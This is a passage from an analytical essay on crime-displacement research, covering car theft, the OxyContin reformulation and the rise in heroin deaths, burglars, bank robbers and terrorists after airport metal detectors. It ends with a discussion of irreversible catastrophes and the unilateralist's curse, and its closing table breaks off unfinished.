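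The timing in other countries supports the view that immobilisers reduced car theft. Farrell and Brown (2015) reported that car theft fell earlier in the parts of Australia and Canada that introduced immobilisers earlier. Teenage offending fell disproportionately, as we would expect if better security mostly deters beginners. The regional timing is more persuasive than a single national trend, because a general decline in crime would not explain why theft fell first where immobilisers were introduced first. However, the regions that introduced them first may also have been doing more about car theft in other ways.

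### What went with little switching

Switching seems to have been rarest where a measure quickly reached nearly every instance of the means it targeted. Coverage alone does not guarantee this, since the Dutch gas supply became safe for everyone and total suicides still rose. But low coverage leaves the best substitute available, an unprotected version of the same thing, as with older cars, which a thief who could steal a new car already had the skill to steal.

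Removing a means reduces crime only if the next-best alternative is worse for the offender. A motorcycle thief could have learned to steal cars, but learning was hardly worth the effort if he only wanted a ride home. Professional thieves had more to gain from learning, and in Britain they seem to have been the ones who kept stealing after steering locks were introduced. Measures that worked well against casual offenders may therefore be much less effective against committed ones.

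Displacement also depends on whether offenders can tell which targets are protected. A British thief could tell from the number plate which cars to avoid. Nuisance callers in New Jersey could not tell who had Caller-ID, and Hesseling reported no sign that the calls had shifted from the 57 areas where it was available to the 155 where it was not. Hidden protection can therefore reduce displacement even when coverage is low, as Clarke and Weisburd had suggested for tracking devices in cars. Secrecy matters less when coverage is full, because offenders have no unprotected targets to find.

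Measures also worked better when they depended on a few organizations rather than on many individuals. Gas suppliers and phone companies could change their own systems, and a few manufacturers could fit a device to every new car, so nobody had to persuade each household or driver to take precautions. The German helmet law depended on individual riders, and it had no visible effect on theft until the police started fining those without helmets.

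These features are hard to separate because they tended to occur together. The safer gas was widely distributed, came from a few suppliers, and affected people whose crisis might pass. Nobody can tell from one such case, or even a dozen, which of these mattered most. Also, nobody stood to profit from selling poisonous gas to British households again, whereas dealers have an obvious reason to supply something else when a manufacturer reformulates a drug to make it harder to abuse.

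## What happens when a market can supply a substitute

A joyrider who can't start a locked car has to find another way to get a ride, and many joyriders don't bother. A drug user whose usual pills disappear only has to find a dealer, who already has a supplier, a smuggling route and a price that people will pay.

This weakens Cornish and Clarke's argument from choice-structuring properties. They expected skill and effort to keep many offenders from switching, but in a market only the seller needs the skill. Offenders are also easy to replace in a market, and some businesses plan for it. *How the Reformulation of OxyContin Ignited the Heroin Epidemic* (Evans, Lieber and Power, 2018) describes the Xalisco Boys, a Mexican heroin network of independent cells in American cities. Each cell took orders by telephone and sent a driver to meet the customer. The cells constantly changed their junior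 staff to avoid detection, so an arrested driver was probably a small loss.

Alpert, Powell and Pacula (2018), in *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes*, distinguished two ways a market can undo a shortage: higher prices can attract new producers, or users can move to another drug. The first happened when the United States controlled methamphetamine precursors, the chemicals from which illegal laboratories make the drug. The paper cites work by Cunningham and Finlay and by Dobkin and others, who found that the controls affected prices only briefly because producers switched to unregulated chemicals. Users could keep buying methamphetamine without knowing that it was made differently.

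### A pill that resisted crushing

OxyContin is the best-studied example of the second kind, and the hardest case for anyone who favours denial. Purdue Pharma introduced it in the United States in 1996 as a prescription painkiller. Its active ingredient, oxycodone, is an opioid, the family of drugs that includes morphine and heroin. An OxyContin pill held up to 80 mg, enough for twelve hours of pain relief, whereas Percocet, another oxycodone pill, held at most 10 mg. OxyContin released its dose slowly only if the patient swallowed it whole. Anyone who crushed it could snort or inject the full dose at once.

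In August 2010 Purdue replaced the original OxyContin pill with a version that turned into a gummy lump when crushed. The company stopped shipping the old pills on 5 August and began shipping the new ones four days later, without public notice or a change in price. The old pills made up 7.4% of OxyContin prescriptions by January 2011 and 0.6% by December.

Few of the successful measures against theft or suicide had conditions as good as the reformulation of OxyContin. One company controlled the product and changed the whole supply within months, so users had little chance to stock up. They could still swallow too many of the new pills, and some found laborious ways to defeat the abuse-deterrent design, but self-reported misuse of OxyContin fell by about 40% between 2010 and 2014. Over the same period, heroin deaths rose from 1.0 to 3.4 per 100,000 people.

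### Comparing the states

Two national trends changing in the same year is weak evidence that one caused the other, especially as governments were also tightening the rules on painkillers at the time. Alpert and colleagues therefore compared states. Between 2004 and 2009, the share of people who misused OxyContin ranged from 0.26% in Illinois to 1.15% in Rhode Island. If the new pill pushed users towards heroin, heroin deaths should have risen most in the states where misuse of the old pill had been most common. Before 2010, OxyContin misuse and heroin deaths were almost unrelated across states (the correlation was 0.019), so earlier differences between states are unlikely to explain a link that appeared later.

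For each extra percentage point of OxyContin misuse before the change, a state's misuse of the drug fell by 0.8 points more afterward, and its heroin death rate in 2013 was 2.5 per 100,000 higher. That is about 3.1 extra heroin deaths per 100,000 people for each point of misuse that the new pill removed. Misuse of painkillers in general did not predict the rise in heroin deaths, and leaving out Florida, which was closing its pain clinics, made little difference.

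Alpert and colleagues estimated that heroin deaths would have grown by 21% between 2010 and 2013, instead of 101%, without the reformulated OxyContin. On that estimate, the reformulation caused as much as 80% of the growth. But they had to extrapolate to a state with no OxyContin misuse, and no such state existed.

We can use the 3.1 figure to estimate how many people switched to heroin. One percentage point is 1,000 people in every 100,000, so there were about 3.1 extra heroin deaths a year for every 1,000 people who stopped misusing OxyContin. Evans and colleagues put the yearly risk of a fatal overdose at 0.5% for heroin users and 0.15% for people who misuse painkillers. At 0.5%, roughly 620 of the 1,000 must have switched. If new heroin users died at twice that rate, the estimate falls to about 310.

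In the substitution model, a drug that is 3.3 times as deadly cancels the benefit once 30% of blocked users switch to it, and both estimates exceed 30%. The true break-even point is probably higher, because people who crushed OxyContin must have faced a higher than average risk from painkillers. A small survey of OxyContin users in treatment found that a lower share, 23%, had switched to heroin. A third had replaced OxyContin with other drugs, and 70% of that third had chosen heroin. Only 3% said they had given up drugs, though the survey would have missed anyone who gave up without treatment.

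Alpert and colleagues found no significant change in total overdose deaths through 2013, and concluded that switching had eliminated the benefit. This result probably deserves less weight than the heroin result, because deaths from prescription opioids had already been rising faster in states with more OxyContin misuse, and the estimates for total deaths were too noisy to rule out a modest gain or loss.

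Evans and colleagues used monthly figures to estimate when each trend changed. Shipments of oxycodone stopped growing in the third quarter of 2010, and heroin deaths began to climb in September, the month after the switch. None of the seven other opioids that the Drug Enforcement Administration tracks showed a significant downturn at that point. Pharmacies were still selling their old stock in September, so the rise in heroin deaths is almost too early to be an effect of the switch. For that reason, Alpert and colleagues dated the main effect from 2011.

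Evans and colleagues also sorted the states into four groups, by how much oxycodone they had received and by their earlier heroin death rate, a rough measure of how easily people could buy heroin. Through 2012, combined deaths from heroin and other opioids grew more slowly than before in every group except the one where both drugs were plentiful. Among states with high oxycodone use, the difference between those with plentiful heroin and those with scarce heroin was statistically significant. The slowdown where heroin was scarce became less clear when they added data from 2013 and 2014.

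The abstract of "How the Reformulation of OxyContin Ignited the Heroin Epidemic" states as fact that a heroin death replaced each opioid death prevented. The paper's national test could not reject that possibility, but this does not show that it happened.

### Seven years later

Supporters of the new pill could still hope for a delayed benefit. People already dependent might switch to heroin, but fewer newcomers would start with OxyContin, so eventually there would be fewer people to switch. Powell and Pacula (2021) looked for this benefit in *The Evolving Consequences of OxyContin Reformulation on Drug Overdoses* by extending the same comparison between states to 2017.

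Powell and Pacula found that the link between earlier OxyContin misuse and heroin deaths kept strengthening until 2016. From 2013, deaths from synthetic opioids, mainly illegally made fentanyl, also rose fastest in the states where OxyContin misuse had been highest. They argue that the reformulation gave illegal sellers many new customers, and that the sellers responded to the extra demand, after about three years, by using fentanyl, which is far stronger than heroin, as a cheap filler.

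The harm also reached people who may never have used OxyContin. Cocaine deaths rose in the same states after a similar delay, but those that didn't involve a synthetic opioid hardly changed. Sellers may have been mixing fentanyl into cocaine, although some users may have combined the drugs themselves. The substitution model includes what blocked users do next but omits how a larger illegal market affects everyone else who buys from it.

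Powell and Pacula estimate that the reformulation added 1.7 overdose deaths per 100,000 people in 2013, an increase of 14%. In 2017 it added 11.6, more than doubling the death rate. They found no sign that fewer people were becoming dependent, since first-time admissions for heroin treatment rose faster in the more exposed states.

The figure for 2017 needs more caution than the one for 2013. It implies that overdose deaths would have fallen gradually after 2010 if Purdue had kept the old pill, and Powell and Pacula conceded that this may come from extrapolating too far. Over seven years, the states may also have differed in other relevant ways. For instance, dealers east of the Mississippi traditionally sold white powder heroin, while those in the west sold black tar. If that affected how easily fentanyl spread, some of the result attributed to the reformulation could be due to the type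 of heroin instead.

### Was it the new pill or the shortage of pills?

Most of the oxycodone pills Americans took were not OxyContin. *The OxyContin Reformulation Revisited* (2021) used sales data that separate OxyContin from generic oxycodone, and estimated a 68% substitution from the brand to the generic after the reformulation. Exposure to generic oxycodone predicted the later heroin deaths, but exposure to OxyContin did not once the analysis accounted for the generic drug. Leaving out the generic drug reproduced the earlier finding that OxyContin exposure predicted those deaths.

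That objection is serious because other companies legally made something very close to OxyContin. Alpert and colleagues had argued that no producer could make up the shortfall, since Purdue was the only legal maker of OxyContin itself. Evans and colleagues measured exposure by shipments of all oxycodone, so their comparison can't separate the brand from the generic drug either. Powell and Pacula repeated their analysis with shipments of OxyContin alone and got similar but noisier results, but they controlled for painkiller misuse in general, not for generic oxycodone.

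Lundstrom, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing the effects of decreasing prescription opioid shipments*, raised a related doubt about West Virginia, one of the states with the most OxyContin misuse. They tested which date best explained the shift from prescription to illegal opioids among the state's overdose deaths, and the best fit was the third quarter of 2011, a year after the reformulation, when total shipments of oxycodone and hydrocodone tablets peaked. That date's advantage over the others was fairly small, and the result comes from one state. They also modelled each drug type's share of the deaths, which can change even if the number of deaths from illegal opioids does not.

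Florida's crackdown on pain clinics may explain some of the later shift. By 2010 the state had more than 900 of these clinics, and many sold pills on the spot to visitors from as far away as Ohio. The most effective measures came in the second half of 2011. Evans and colleagues found that in the states whose residents seemed to use the clinics, the most likely date for the change in heroin deaths was October 2011, when the full set of reforms took effect. By the end of 2014, heroin deaths had risen 4.5-fold in those states and 3.5-fold elsewhere, so the researchers thought the crackdown could explain at most a quarter of the rise in those states.

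So the critics may well be right that the new pill gets too much of the blame. That would help Purdue's reputation more than the case for denial, because in the critics' account people still switched, first to the nearest legal equivalent and then to heroin when that ran short too. The dispute is mainly over which restriction led people to heroin.

### Why the market recovered

People who are dependent on opioids keep wanting them. Heroin was also a close substitute, and it had become cheap, with the inflation-adjusted price of a pure gram falling from more than $3,000 in 1981 to less than $500 in 2012. No company or agency controlled the supply, and anyone who could deliver heroin stood to make money. Profit also draws people into smuggling restricted computer chips.

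These conditions usually occur together, but comparing the four groups of states can separate one of them from the rest. States with high oxycodone use presumably all had many dependent users, yet the early results were better where heroin was scarce. That suggests the supply of the substitute mattered as well as the demand for it. But heroin did not stay scarce. Mexican suppliers were already moving into suburbs and rural areas, and heroin deaths increased in all four groups.

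### Can a temporary shortage save lives?

Defenders of denial can reply that a measure can be worthwhile even if its effect is temporary. Suppose a drug kills 100 people a month, and a new control halves the deaths at once but loses its effect steadily over a year. It will have prevented about 300 deaths, and some of the people who survived may have found treatment during that year. An evaluation based only on the drug's price a year later would miss these benefits and wrongly conclude that the control achieved nothing.

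I find the arithmetic hard to fault, the defender may add, and for methamphetamine it could well apply.

There, producers mostly restored the supply of the same drug, so users who had gone without were no worse off than before. The reply fails when the shortage leads users to something more dangerous. For the first two years after the OxyContin reformulation, the most favorable finding is that deaths rose more slowly where heroin was scarce, with no detectable gain nationally. Evans and colleagues roughly calculated that, in the long run, the new pill might prevent 120 opioid and heroin deaths a year. Powell and Pacula's estimate for 2017 comes to about 38,000 additional deaths in a country of 325 million. Even if that is a hundred times too high, the additional deaths in 2017 alone would be about three times the number the pill might prevent in a year.

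The reply is stronger before many people are dependent. Alpert and colleagues suggested that a harder-to-abuse pill might do more good in countries where opioid problems were only beginning, because it could deter new users without sending many existing users to illegal sellers. This can't be tested with the American evidence, since OxyContin had been on sale for fourteen years by 2010. For people who were already dependent, Alpert and colleagues thought treatment was likely to work better than restricting one drug, and that any restriction should also cover the substitutes.

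## Whether determined offenders behave differently

After Purdue reformulated OxyContin, many people dependent on opioids switched to heroin. A critic of situational prevention might expect anyone who wants something badly enough to find a substitute too. On this view, joyriders and stranded teenagers are easy to deter, so what stops them is a poor guide to what would stop professional robbers or terrorist groups.

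"Determined" can mean committed or organised. A committed offender will put up with more trouble, danger or delay to offend. An organised offender has colleagues and money, and perhaps someone to take over if the police catch him. An addict who burgles houses may be very committed but hardly organised.

### What burglars and robbers say they do

Bennett and Wright asked 128 imprisoned burglars what they did when they could not complete a burglary. According to Hesseling, nearly half said this had never happened to them. That left slightly more than 64 burglars. Of these, 43% (about thirty people) said they had gone elsewhere, 41% said they had given up, for the time being or for good, and 16% said it depended.

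Dutch burglars were more persistent. Of those who had failed to break into a house, 72% said they had chosen another. Researchers also asked burglars what they would do if they couldn't complete a burglary. Thirty per cent said they would find another target, 36% would turn to another crime, 25% would use a different method and only 4% would stop. Hesseling classed two-thirds of the answers as displacement, but the usual definition also includes changing method, which raises the total to 91%. However, this question was hypothetical, and burglars may be reluctant to admit how easily they give up.

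Cromwell and colleagues interviewed 30 active burglars who were addicted to drugs, and found that a watching neighbour, a dog or an alarm often put them off, even though addicts need money every day and might be expected to be the least able to stop. Sometimes they burgled another house instead, but just as often they borrowed money, shoplifted, or sold something they had come by honestly. A study of 89 addicts in Amsterdam found that both their drug use and their inclination to commit crime for drug money fluctuated. These findings conflict less with the OxyContin case than they seem to, because the burglars had lost one way of paying for a drug, whereas the OxyContin users had lost the drug itself.

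Addicts also differ from one another. Bieleman and Kroes sorted 62 addicts in the Dutch city of Groningen into seven types, and judged that three of these, half the sample, were inclined to switch when blocked. Those with long criminal careers and many prison terms were also likely to become more aggressive. More encouragingly, Gabor and colleagues found that most imprisoned armed robbers who claimed to have given up robbery had moved to less violent crimes. Occasional robbers preferred fraud, and chronic robbers preferred drug dealing.

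Hesseling doubted that these results apply to offenders in general, since the researchers had mostly interviewed prisoners and addicts. That bias is useful for studying how committed offenders behave. Even among burglars who had been imprisoned for burglary, about two in five said they gave up when something stopped them. The interviews are less informative about a measure that makes every house in a town harder to enter, because a burglar who moves on to the next house assumes it will be easier.

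### Two red-light districts

Roger Matthews's work in London comes closer to a direct comparison. The campaign of patrols and street closures in Finsbury Park displaced very little prostitution. Some of the women there were "away-day" workers who came to London by train each morning, and Matthews thought many of the women were only marginally committed to the work and stopped. He then studied a similar campaign in another part of London, where the women were much more committed. There the trade moved to other streets and, to some extent, to other hours.

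The detail about the trains supports his explanation. A woman who already travelled into London every day could easily have gone to a different district, so she is unlikely to have stopped for lack of anywhere else to work. But the two places compared may have differed in other ways, such as whether there were suitable streets nearby. Calling people committed because they moved would also make the explanation true by definition, so a better test would measure commitment before the campaign began.

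### Banks and post offices

After 1,300 London post offices installed screens between cashiers and customers, robberies fell from 266 in 1982 to 21 in 1985. Some robbers switched to threatening staff with guns at the screen, and the number of failed attempts rose. Ekblom argued that these attempts failed because such a robbery is mostly bluff, and the screen puts the robber at a psychological disadvantage from the start. The new method was a poor substitute for the robbers, but it may still have been worse for the cashiers, who had a gun pointed at them whether or not the robber got any money.

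The evidence on banks is more mixed. In Germany, Rengier found that better security reduced robberies at the protected banks without increasing them at unprotected ones. However, robbers began wearing masks, carrying firearms and taking hostages. Some turned to other businesses, such as drugstores, and used more violence there. Rengier guessed that this was because shop owners are more likely to fight back when the money is their own.

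Swiss bank hold-ups became less violent after banks installed bulletproof screens, although Grandjean had expected violence to escalate. Robbers moved from well-protected branches to less protected ones, and possibly to cash in transit, but not to post offices or railway ticket offices. Robberies of all commercial targets rose from 74 in 1979 to 119 in 1985, so interest in robbery had plainly not declined.

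Two Australian studies of bank robbery measured different kinds of displacement, so their findings can both be true. Clarke and colleagues found that better-protected banks did not push robbers towards credit unions, petrol stations, motels or shops. Marsden found that robbers moved from protected branches to unprotected ones in the same area, and that a branch's risk rose as more of its competitors hired guards. As with steering locks, a committed thief first looks for the same kind of target without the protection, so a bank that hires a guard may divert some robbers to a nearby bank.

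Organisation also helps offenders make smaller adjustments that a burglar working alone could hardly make. Van Gemert watched drug dealers respond to the police on two streets in Amsterdam. They used radios to warn one another about undercover officers and observation posts, changed their hours and locations, and disguised themselves or spoke foreign languages so that officers would not recognise them.

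### Hijackings and metal detectors

Terrorist groups are often committed and organised, and researchers have studied one measure against them, airport metal detectors, for decades. Airports in the United States installed the detectors on 5 January 1973. A month later the aviation regulator required police at passenger checkpoints, and the United States and Cuba agreed to return hijackers or put them on trial. Hijackings of flights from American airports had peaked at 39 in 1969 and fell to two in 1973.

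In *An Economic Study of US Aircraft Hijacking*, the economist Landes observed that the authorities caught every hijacker between 1973 and 1976. He estimated that without mandatory screening, and if the chance of capture had stayed at its 1972 level, there would have been between 41 and 67 more hijackings in those years than the 11 that took place. But Landes counted only hijackings, so he could not have detected whether some would-be hijackers kidnapped people instead.

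Walter Enders and Todd Sandler, also economists, expected that this had happened. The University of Alabama's *Researchers Use Economic Tools in Analyzing Terrorism* quotes Enders comparing terrorist groups to business firms that economise on scarce resources. In the version of the theory that Enders and Sandler (2001), in *Patterns of Transnational Terrorism, 1970-99*, set out, a group has limited resources and divides them between attacks and legal activities such as propaganda. It tries to maximise its expected utility,

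*E*(*U*) = π*U*(*W*ₛ) + (1 − π)*U*(*W*ꜰ)

where π is the chance that an attack succeeds, and *W*ₛ and *W*ꜰ are what the group ends up with after success and after failure, with political gains converted into money. The group then divides its spending on attacks so that an extra dollar brings the same expected gain whichever kind of attack it pays for. Metal detectors lower π for hijackings, so the group moves some of its money to other kinds of attack. By contrast, freezing its assets or infiltrating it leaves less to spend on attacks of every kind.

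This helps explain why an organised group might switch when a joyrider would not. The group has people and money it means to use, whereas the joyrider has no budget set aside for crime. Switching still isn't inevitable under the theory, because the group can also put more of its resources into legal activities.

Enders and Sandler (1993), in *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, had tested the idea on quarterly counts of transnational attacks from 1968 to 1988. They used a vector autoregression, a model in which the number of attacks of each kind depends on the recent numbers of every kind. A simplified version with only hijackings (*h*) and kidnappings (*k*) has two equations:

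*h*ₜ = *a*₁ + *b*₁*h*ₜ₋₁ + *c*₁*k*ₜ₋₁ + *m*₁*M*ₜ + error

*k*ₜ = *a*₂ + *b*₂*h*ₜ₋₁ + *c*₂*k*ₜ₋₁ + *m*₂*M*ₜ + error

*M* is 0 before the metal detectors and 1 afterwards. If *m*₁ is negative and *m*₂ is positive, hijackings fell and kidnappings rose when the detectors arrived, even after allowing for the earlier movements in each. Enders and Sandler found this pattern, and assassinations and hostage sieges also increased. Attacks they classed as diplomatic incidents fell along with hijackings, which looks like diffusion of benefits.

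Enders and Sandler found a similar trade-off at embassies. Fortifying them reduced sieges in the long run but increased assassinations. They later explained that the earlier attacks had usually injured nobody, whereas the later ones killed embassy staff who had left the secure grounds. This is malign displacement, and anyone counting only attacks on embassies would have called the policy a success. In an account published by the US National Science Foundation, Sandler concluded that the shift from attacking buildings to attacking people may have meant fewer incidents but greater harm to people.

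### How much substitution was there?

The best summary of the size of the effect is the pooled estimate by Lum, Kennedy and Sherley (2006) in *The Effectiveness of Counter-Terrorism Strategies*. They went through more than 20,000 studies of terrorism and found only seven that evaluated a counterterrorism programme with moderate rigour, five of them on airport security. CrimeSolutions, which rates crime programmes for the US Justice Department, reports that hijackings fell by about 6.25 per period and events of other kinds rose by about 6.8. Both changes were statistically significant, but the combined change was not.

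Dividing one by the other gives a displacement rate *D* of about 1.1, far higher than researchers usually find for ordinary crime. This figure is less reliable than it looks. Four of the five studies used data from between 1968 and 1988, so they were largely re-examining the same attacks. The other events were a mixture of bombings, assassinations, hostage-taking and deaths, so their total is not a clean count of attacks. A variable that switches on in early 1973 will also pick up any other lasting change at about that time, including the agreement with Cuba and any separate reason for the growth of kidnapping.

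Dugan, LaFree and Piquero (2005), in *Testing a Rational Choice Model of Airline Hijackings*, asked whether anti-hijacking measures had deterred terrorists. They analysed the number of days between successive attempts, using 826 attempts worldwide up to 1985. After the measures of early 1973, the rate of new attempts by non-terrorists was about 63% lower, allowing for other factors. They found no significant fall for terrorists, and concluded that the policies had deterred only non-terrorists.

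The coefficients are less discouraging. The estimate for terrorists is a fall of about 47%, but it is based on only 123 hijackings, and its 95% confidence interval runs from a 77% fall to a 17% rise. The difference between the two groups could easily be due to chance, and Dugan and colleagues called the support for it weak.

Geography could also explain the gap. Only five of the terrorist hijackings had begun in the United States, where the measures first took effect, and other countries introduced metal detectors more gradually. For all hijackings that began outside the United States, whatever the motive, the rate fell by about 48%, almost exactly the figure for terrorists. The terrorists may have responded like other hijackers at the same airports. The gap could then be due to low coverage rather than commitment. Low coverage also let British thieves turn to cars without steering locks.

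### Deadlier attacks on protected targets

A group that still wants to attack a protected target might use more force to get through. Henda Hsu and David McDowall examined attacks on aviation and American diplomatic targets between 1970 and 2001. According to the University at Albany's *Can Terror Prevention Strategies Backfire?* (2017), they found that these attacks did not become deadlier after security improved. This is consistent with Enders and Sandler, because an assassination away from the embassy is not an attack on the protected building.

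*Suicide Attacks and Hard Targets* gives more reason for concern. It covers 1970 to 2016 and finds that attackers use suicide attacks more often against hard targets than against soft ones, and more often succeed with them there. However, it compares different targets, and a military base differs from a market in much more than its security, so the result doesn't show that adding protection to a given target causes suicide attacks. It does cover fifteen years that Hsu and McDowall left out.

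If the security measures that followed the attacks of 11 September 2001 had simply displaced terrorism, attacks on American targets abroad should have increased as attacks at home declined. *A Time-Series Analysis of Terrorism* (Hsu, Vásquez and McDowall, 2018) found no support for this and concluded that the measures had a large influence on targets both inside and outside the United States.

Two years later, the same researchers, Hsu, Vásquez and McDowall (2020), found in *A Deadlier Post-9/11 Terrorism Landscape for the USA Abroad* that the share of attacks on American targets abroad that killed someone had risen from 23% to about 64%. Without Iraq and Afghanistan, where the United States was at war, the rise was only 18 percentage points. The share can also rise without any increase in killing. If 23 of every 100 attacks are fatal and 64 of the nonfatal ones stop, the fatal share becomes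 23 out of 36, or 64%. Security that mostly discourages half-hearted attackers would have this effect.

### Terrorists need things too

In 2006, Clarke and Graeme Newman disputed the claim that situational prevention is useless against terrorists. They argued that even fanatical terrorists depend on targets, weapons, tools and favourable conditions, and that the authorities can make each of these harder to come by. Someone willing to die for a cause may therefore still be unable to get what a particular attack requires.

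They drew on Cornish's crime script, which lays out the stages of a crime from planning to covering one's tracks. Each stage offers a chance to intervene. Clarke later cited their work and similar studies of organised crime as showing that situational prevention can apply to any crime, "however determined the offenders". Organisation makes offenders more capable, but an elaborate attack has more stages than a simple one, so they also depend on more steps succeeding. Governments have used similar reasoning to restrict explosive precursors.

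Cuba shows how a favourable condition can matter to hijackers. Many hijackers in the late 1960s wanted to go there, and in October 1970 the Cuban government made hijacking a crime, a measure that involved no airport searches. Dugan and colleagues found that attempts to divert flights to Cuba then became less frequent, and that their estimated chance of success fell from 86% to 50%. However, most of these hijackers wanted transport, and the researchers found no significant effect on terrorist hijackings, so the case does not show that terrorists respond to the loss of such a condition.

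There is better evidence that terrorists choose targets they are capable of attacking. *Exploring the Continuum of Lethality* finds that militant Islamists in Europe mostly choose soft targets and almost entirely avoid especially well-protected ones. Their plans are also more ambitious early on than later. If security is one reason they scale back their plans, some of the displacement is benign. But we would also expect a preference for soft targets if the displacement objection were right, and soft targets can include crowds, so displacement towards them may not be benign.

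Clarke and Newman's reply works best when every attack a group would consider needs the same thing. Metal detectors protected aircraft, but they could not stop a kidnapping. Enders and Sandler similarly advised governments to steer terrorists towards less harmful kinds of attack, and to make all kinds harder at once by going after the groups' resources or improving intelligence. Economists call measures against the group itself proactive, and measures like metal detectors defensive. *The Trade-Offs of Counterterrorism Policies* (2023) defines defensive measures as those that raise the cost of an attack or lower its chance of success, which is very close to Clarke's definition of a situational measure.

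A group also won't always respond to the same obstacle in the same way. Clauset (2010) found that Palestinian groups' choices depended on public support, rivalry between groups and the countermeasures they expected, and that the influence of these factors changed over time. A displacement rate from the 1970s may therefore predict later displacement poorly, even for groups of the same kind.

### What commitment changes

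More committed offenders seem more likely to switch. The table lists rough displacement rates (*D*) alongside the break-even harm, which is 1/*D* times the original harm.

| Offenders | Displacement rate *D* | Break-even harm of the substitute |
|---|---|---|
| German motorcycle thieves, switching to cars | at most 0.06 | 17 times |
| Imprisoned burglars, going elsewhere | 0.43 | 2.3 times |
| Dutch burglars, choosing another house | 0.72 | 1.4 times |
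| Terrorist groups after metal detectors | about 1.1 | 0.9 times |

Researchers measured each of these rates differently, so the order of the rows is more reliable than the size of the gaps between them. The first row also leaves out any thieves who switched to something other than cars. But even if the true rates for burglars were somewhat lower, a harmful substitute crime would cancel the benefit of a measure against them much more easily than the benefit of a measure against casual thieves.

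Whether the substitute crime is worse seems to depend more on what the offender wants than on how much he wants it. Someone who wants money can often get it less violently, as the armed robbers did when they took up fraud. The apparent movement of property crime in Bogotá also suggests that such people keep looking for ways to get it. But for a group that wants to frighten a government, the extra harm can be part of the attraction, since the group may gain more from an assassination than from a siege in which nobody is hurt.

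The effect of commitment on how long people keep trying is much less certain. The burglars who told Bennett and Wright that they had given up may have gone out again the following week. Enders and Sandler reported that each kind of terrorist attack rises and falls in its own cycle, with longer cycles for more complicated operations such as hijackings. They attributed this to the time that attackers and authorities take to respond to each other. Groups can also use resources to train replacements for the people they lose, so an effort can outlast the people who began it. A quiet year after a new security measure may mean that a group has given up, or that it is still preparing.

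## Partial prevention when one success is irreversible

Suppose a bus company cuts robberies on its routes from 100 a year to 40. Most research on displacement judges a measure by the number of acts it prevented minus the number it displaced, and by that standard this is a good result. The company can replace the stolen money, most victims recover, and the company can learn from the 40 remaining robberies where its precautions are weak.

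This standard can mislead badly when a single act would do irreversible damage, such as releasing a pathogen that kills a large part of humanity. Lowering the expected number of such acts from 2 a year to 0.8 is also a 60% reduction, but the first act does most of the harm, so preventing the second is worth little. Defenders also can't learn from their failures the way makers of safes did each time thieves found a way through the steel.

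Every suicide is irreversible, but a measure that prevents 60 of 100 suicides still saves 60 people. The average prevention rate is misleading only when a single act could destroy or permanently change everything the measure protects.

Some philosophers have proposed a *long reflection*, a period in which humanity puts off irreversible choices while it works out what it ultimately values. Whether or not that is practical, it would require a much stricter standard than reducing the average number of bad acts, because one irreversible act in the third year would defeat its purpose for the remaining centuries. A 90% chance of getting through a thousand years without such an act requires keeping the chance of one to no more than about 0.01% each year.

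### Why punishment comes too late

After a catastrophe that kills billions, nobody could pay adequate compensation, and locking up the culprit would protect very little. The threat of punishment can still deter people beforehand. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) borrow a distinction from military strategy between deterrence by denial, which makes an act harder, and deterrence by punishment, which adds a penalty for it. They point out that although penalties seem to act after the harm, their crucial effect comes earlier, when someone is deciding whether to act.

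That effect depends on the person caring about the penalty. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom (2019) called people who would destroy civilization even if they suffered greatly for it the "apocalyptic residual". He argued that, for a sufficiently destructive technology, these people would make deterrence inadequate even if the authorities were certain to catch every culprit. He thought it plausible that they make up more than one person in a million, or more than 8,000 people in a world of 8 billion.

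The one-in-a-million figure is a guess, and most of those people would lack the skill or patience for a difficult attack. However, Bostrom notes that the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo and Al-Qaeda both sought nuclear and biological weapons, so some people would try.

### When one optimist is enough

Punishment also does little to deter someone who thinks he is doing good. In 1859 a wealthy Australian grazier, Thomas Austin, imported a dozen or two rabbits from England for the hunting and "a touch of home". Many other people could have done the same but had not. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

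*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) uses this as an example of the unilateralist's curse. Several people can each take a step that affects everyone, and each judges independently whether it would do more good than harm. If even one of them thinks it would, that person acts, so the most optimistic person decides for the whole group.

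In their model, each person's estimate is the true value of the step plus a random error. If *p* is the chance that any one person wrongly judges a harmful step to be good, the chance that all *N* of them hold back is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *N* times. The chance that at least one goes ahead is therefore

*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

If the true value is −1 and the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, one person working alone wrongly acts about 16% of the time. The chance that somebody acts rises to about 50% with four people and 97% with twenty. Nobody in the model is selfish or reckless. As the group grows, the average estimate becomes more accurate, but the highest estimate, which determines whether anybody acts, becomes less accurate.

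Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people who could act alone become less willing to do so. They can pool their evidence, hold a vote, or discount their own optimism. In one version of the model, a person deciding alone could act whenever they estimate the value of acting to be above zero, but two people should each require an estimate above 0.54, and four people an estimate above 1. Even letting the tallest person decide would remove the bias, because adding people would no longer add chances of a mistake. American microbiologists took a similar approach in 1974, when a group of them agreed to suspend research on recombinant DNA until a conference had discussed the risks.

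One objection is that lone dissenters have often been right. Bostrom and colleagues concede that history might not have gone better if people had always followed their principle. Their example is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War when most colleagues with the same access would presumably have voted against leaking them. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a reply published online, emphasizes this concession.

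Bostrom and colleagues answer that successes may be more memorable than failures, and that earlier societies may have suppressed dissent so strongly that some extra unilateral action helped them. Historical experience is also a poor guide to irreversible acts, because if a unilateral act had ended civilization, nobody would be here to include it in the comparison. The objection is therefore strong for leaks and scientific heresies, which other people can answer or correct, but much weaker for releasing a pathogen.

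### What a 60% cut achieves

The same formula applies to people who intend harm, with *p* as each person's chance of succeeding in a year. If there are 100 such people, each with a 2% chance, the chance that all of them fail that year is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%, so the chance of at least one success is about 87%. If the risk is constant over time, the average wait for the first success is about six months.

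Now suppose a measure blocks 80% of successes, but a quarter of the blocked actors succeed by another route. The displacement rate *D* is then 0.25 and the net cut is 60%, which would be a respectable result for most measures in the research on ordinary crime. Each actor's chance of success falls to 0.8%, but the chance of at least one success in the year falls only to 55%, and the average wait for the first success rises to about fifteen months.

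The same cut does far more good when the danger is small to begin with:

| Each actor's yearly chance | At least one success in a year | In ten years | In a century | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
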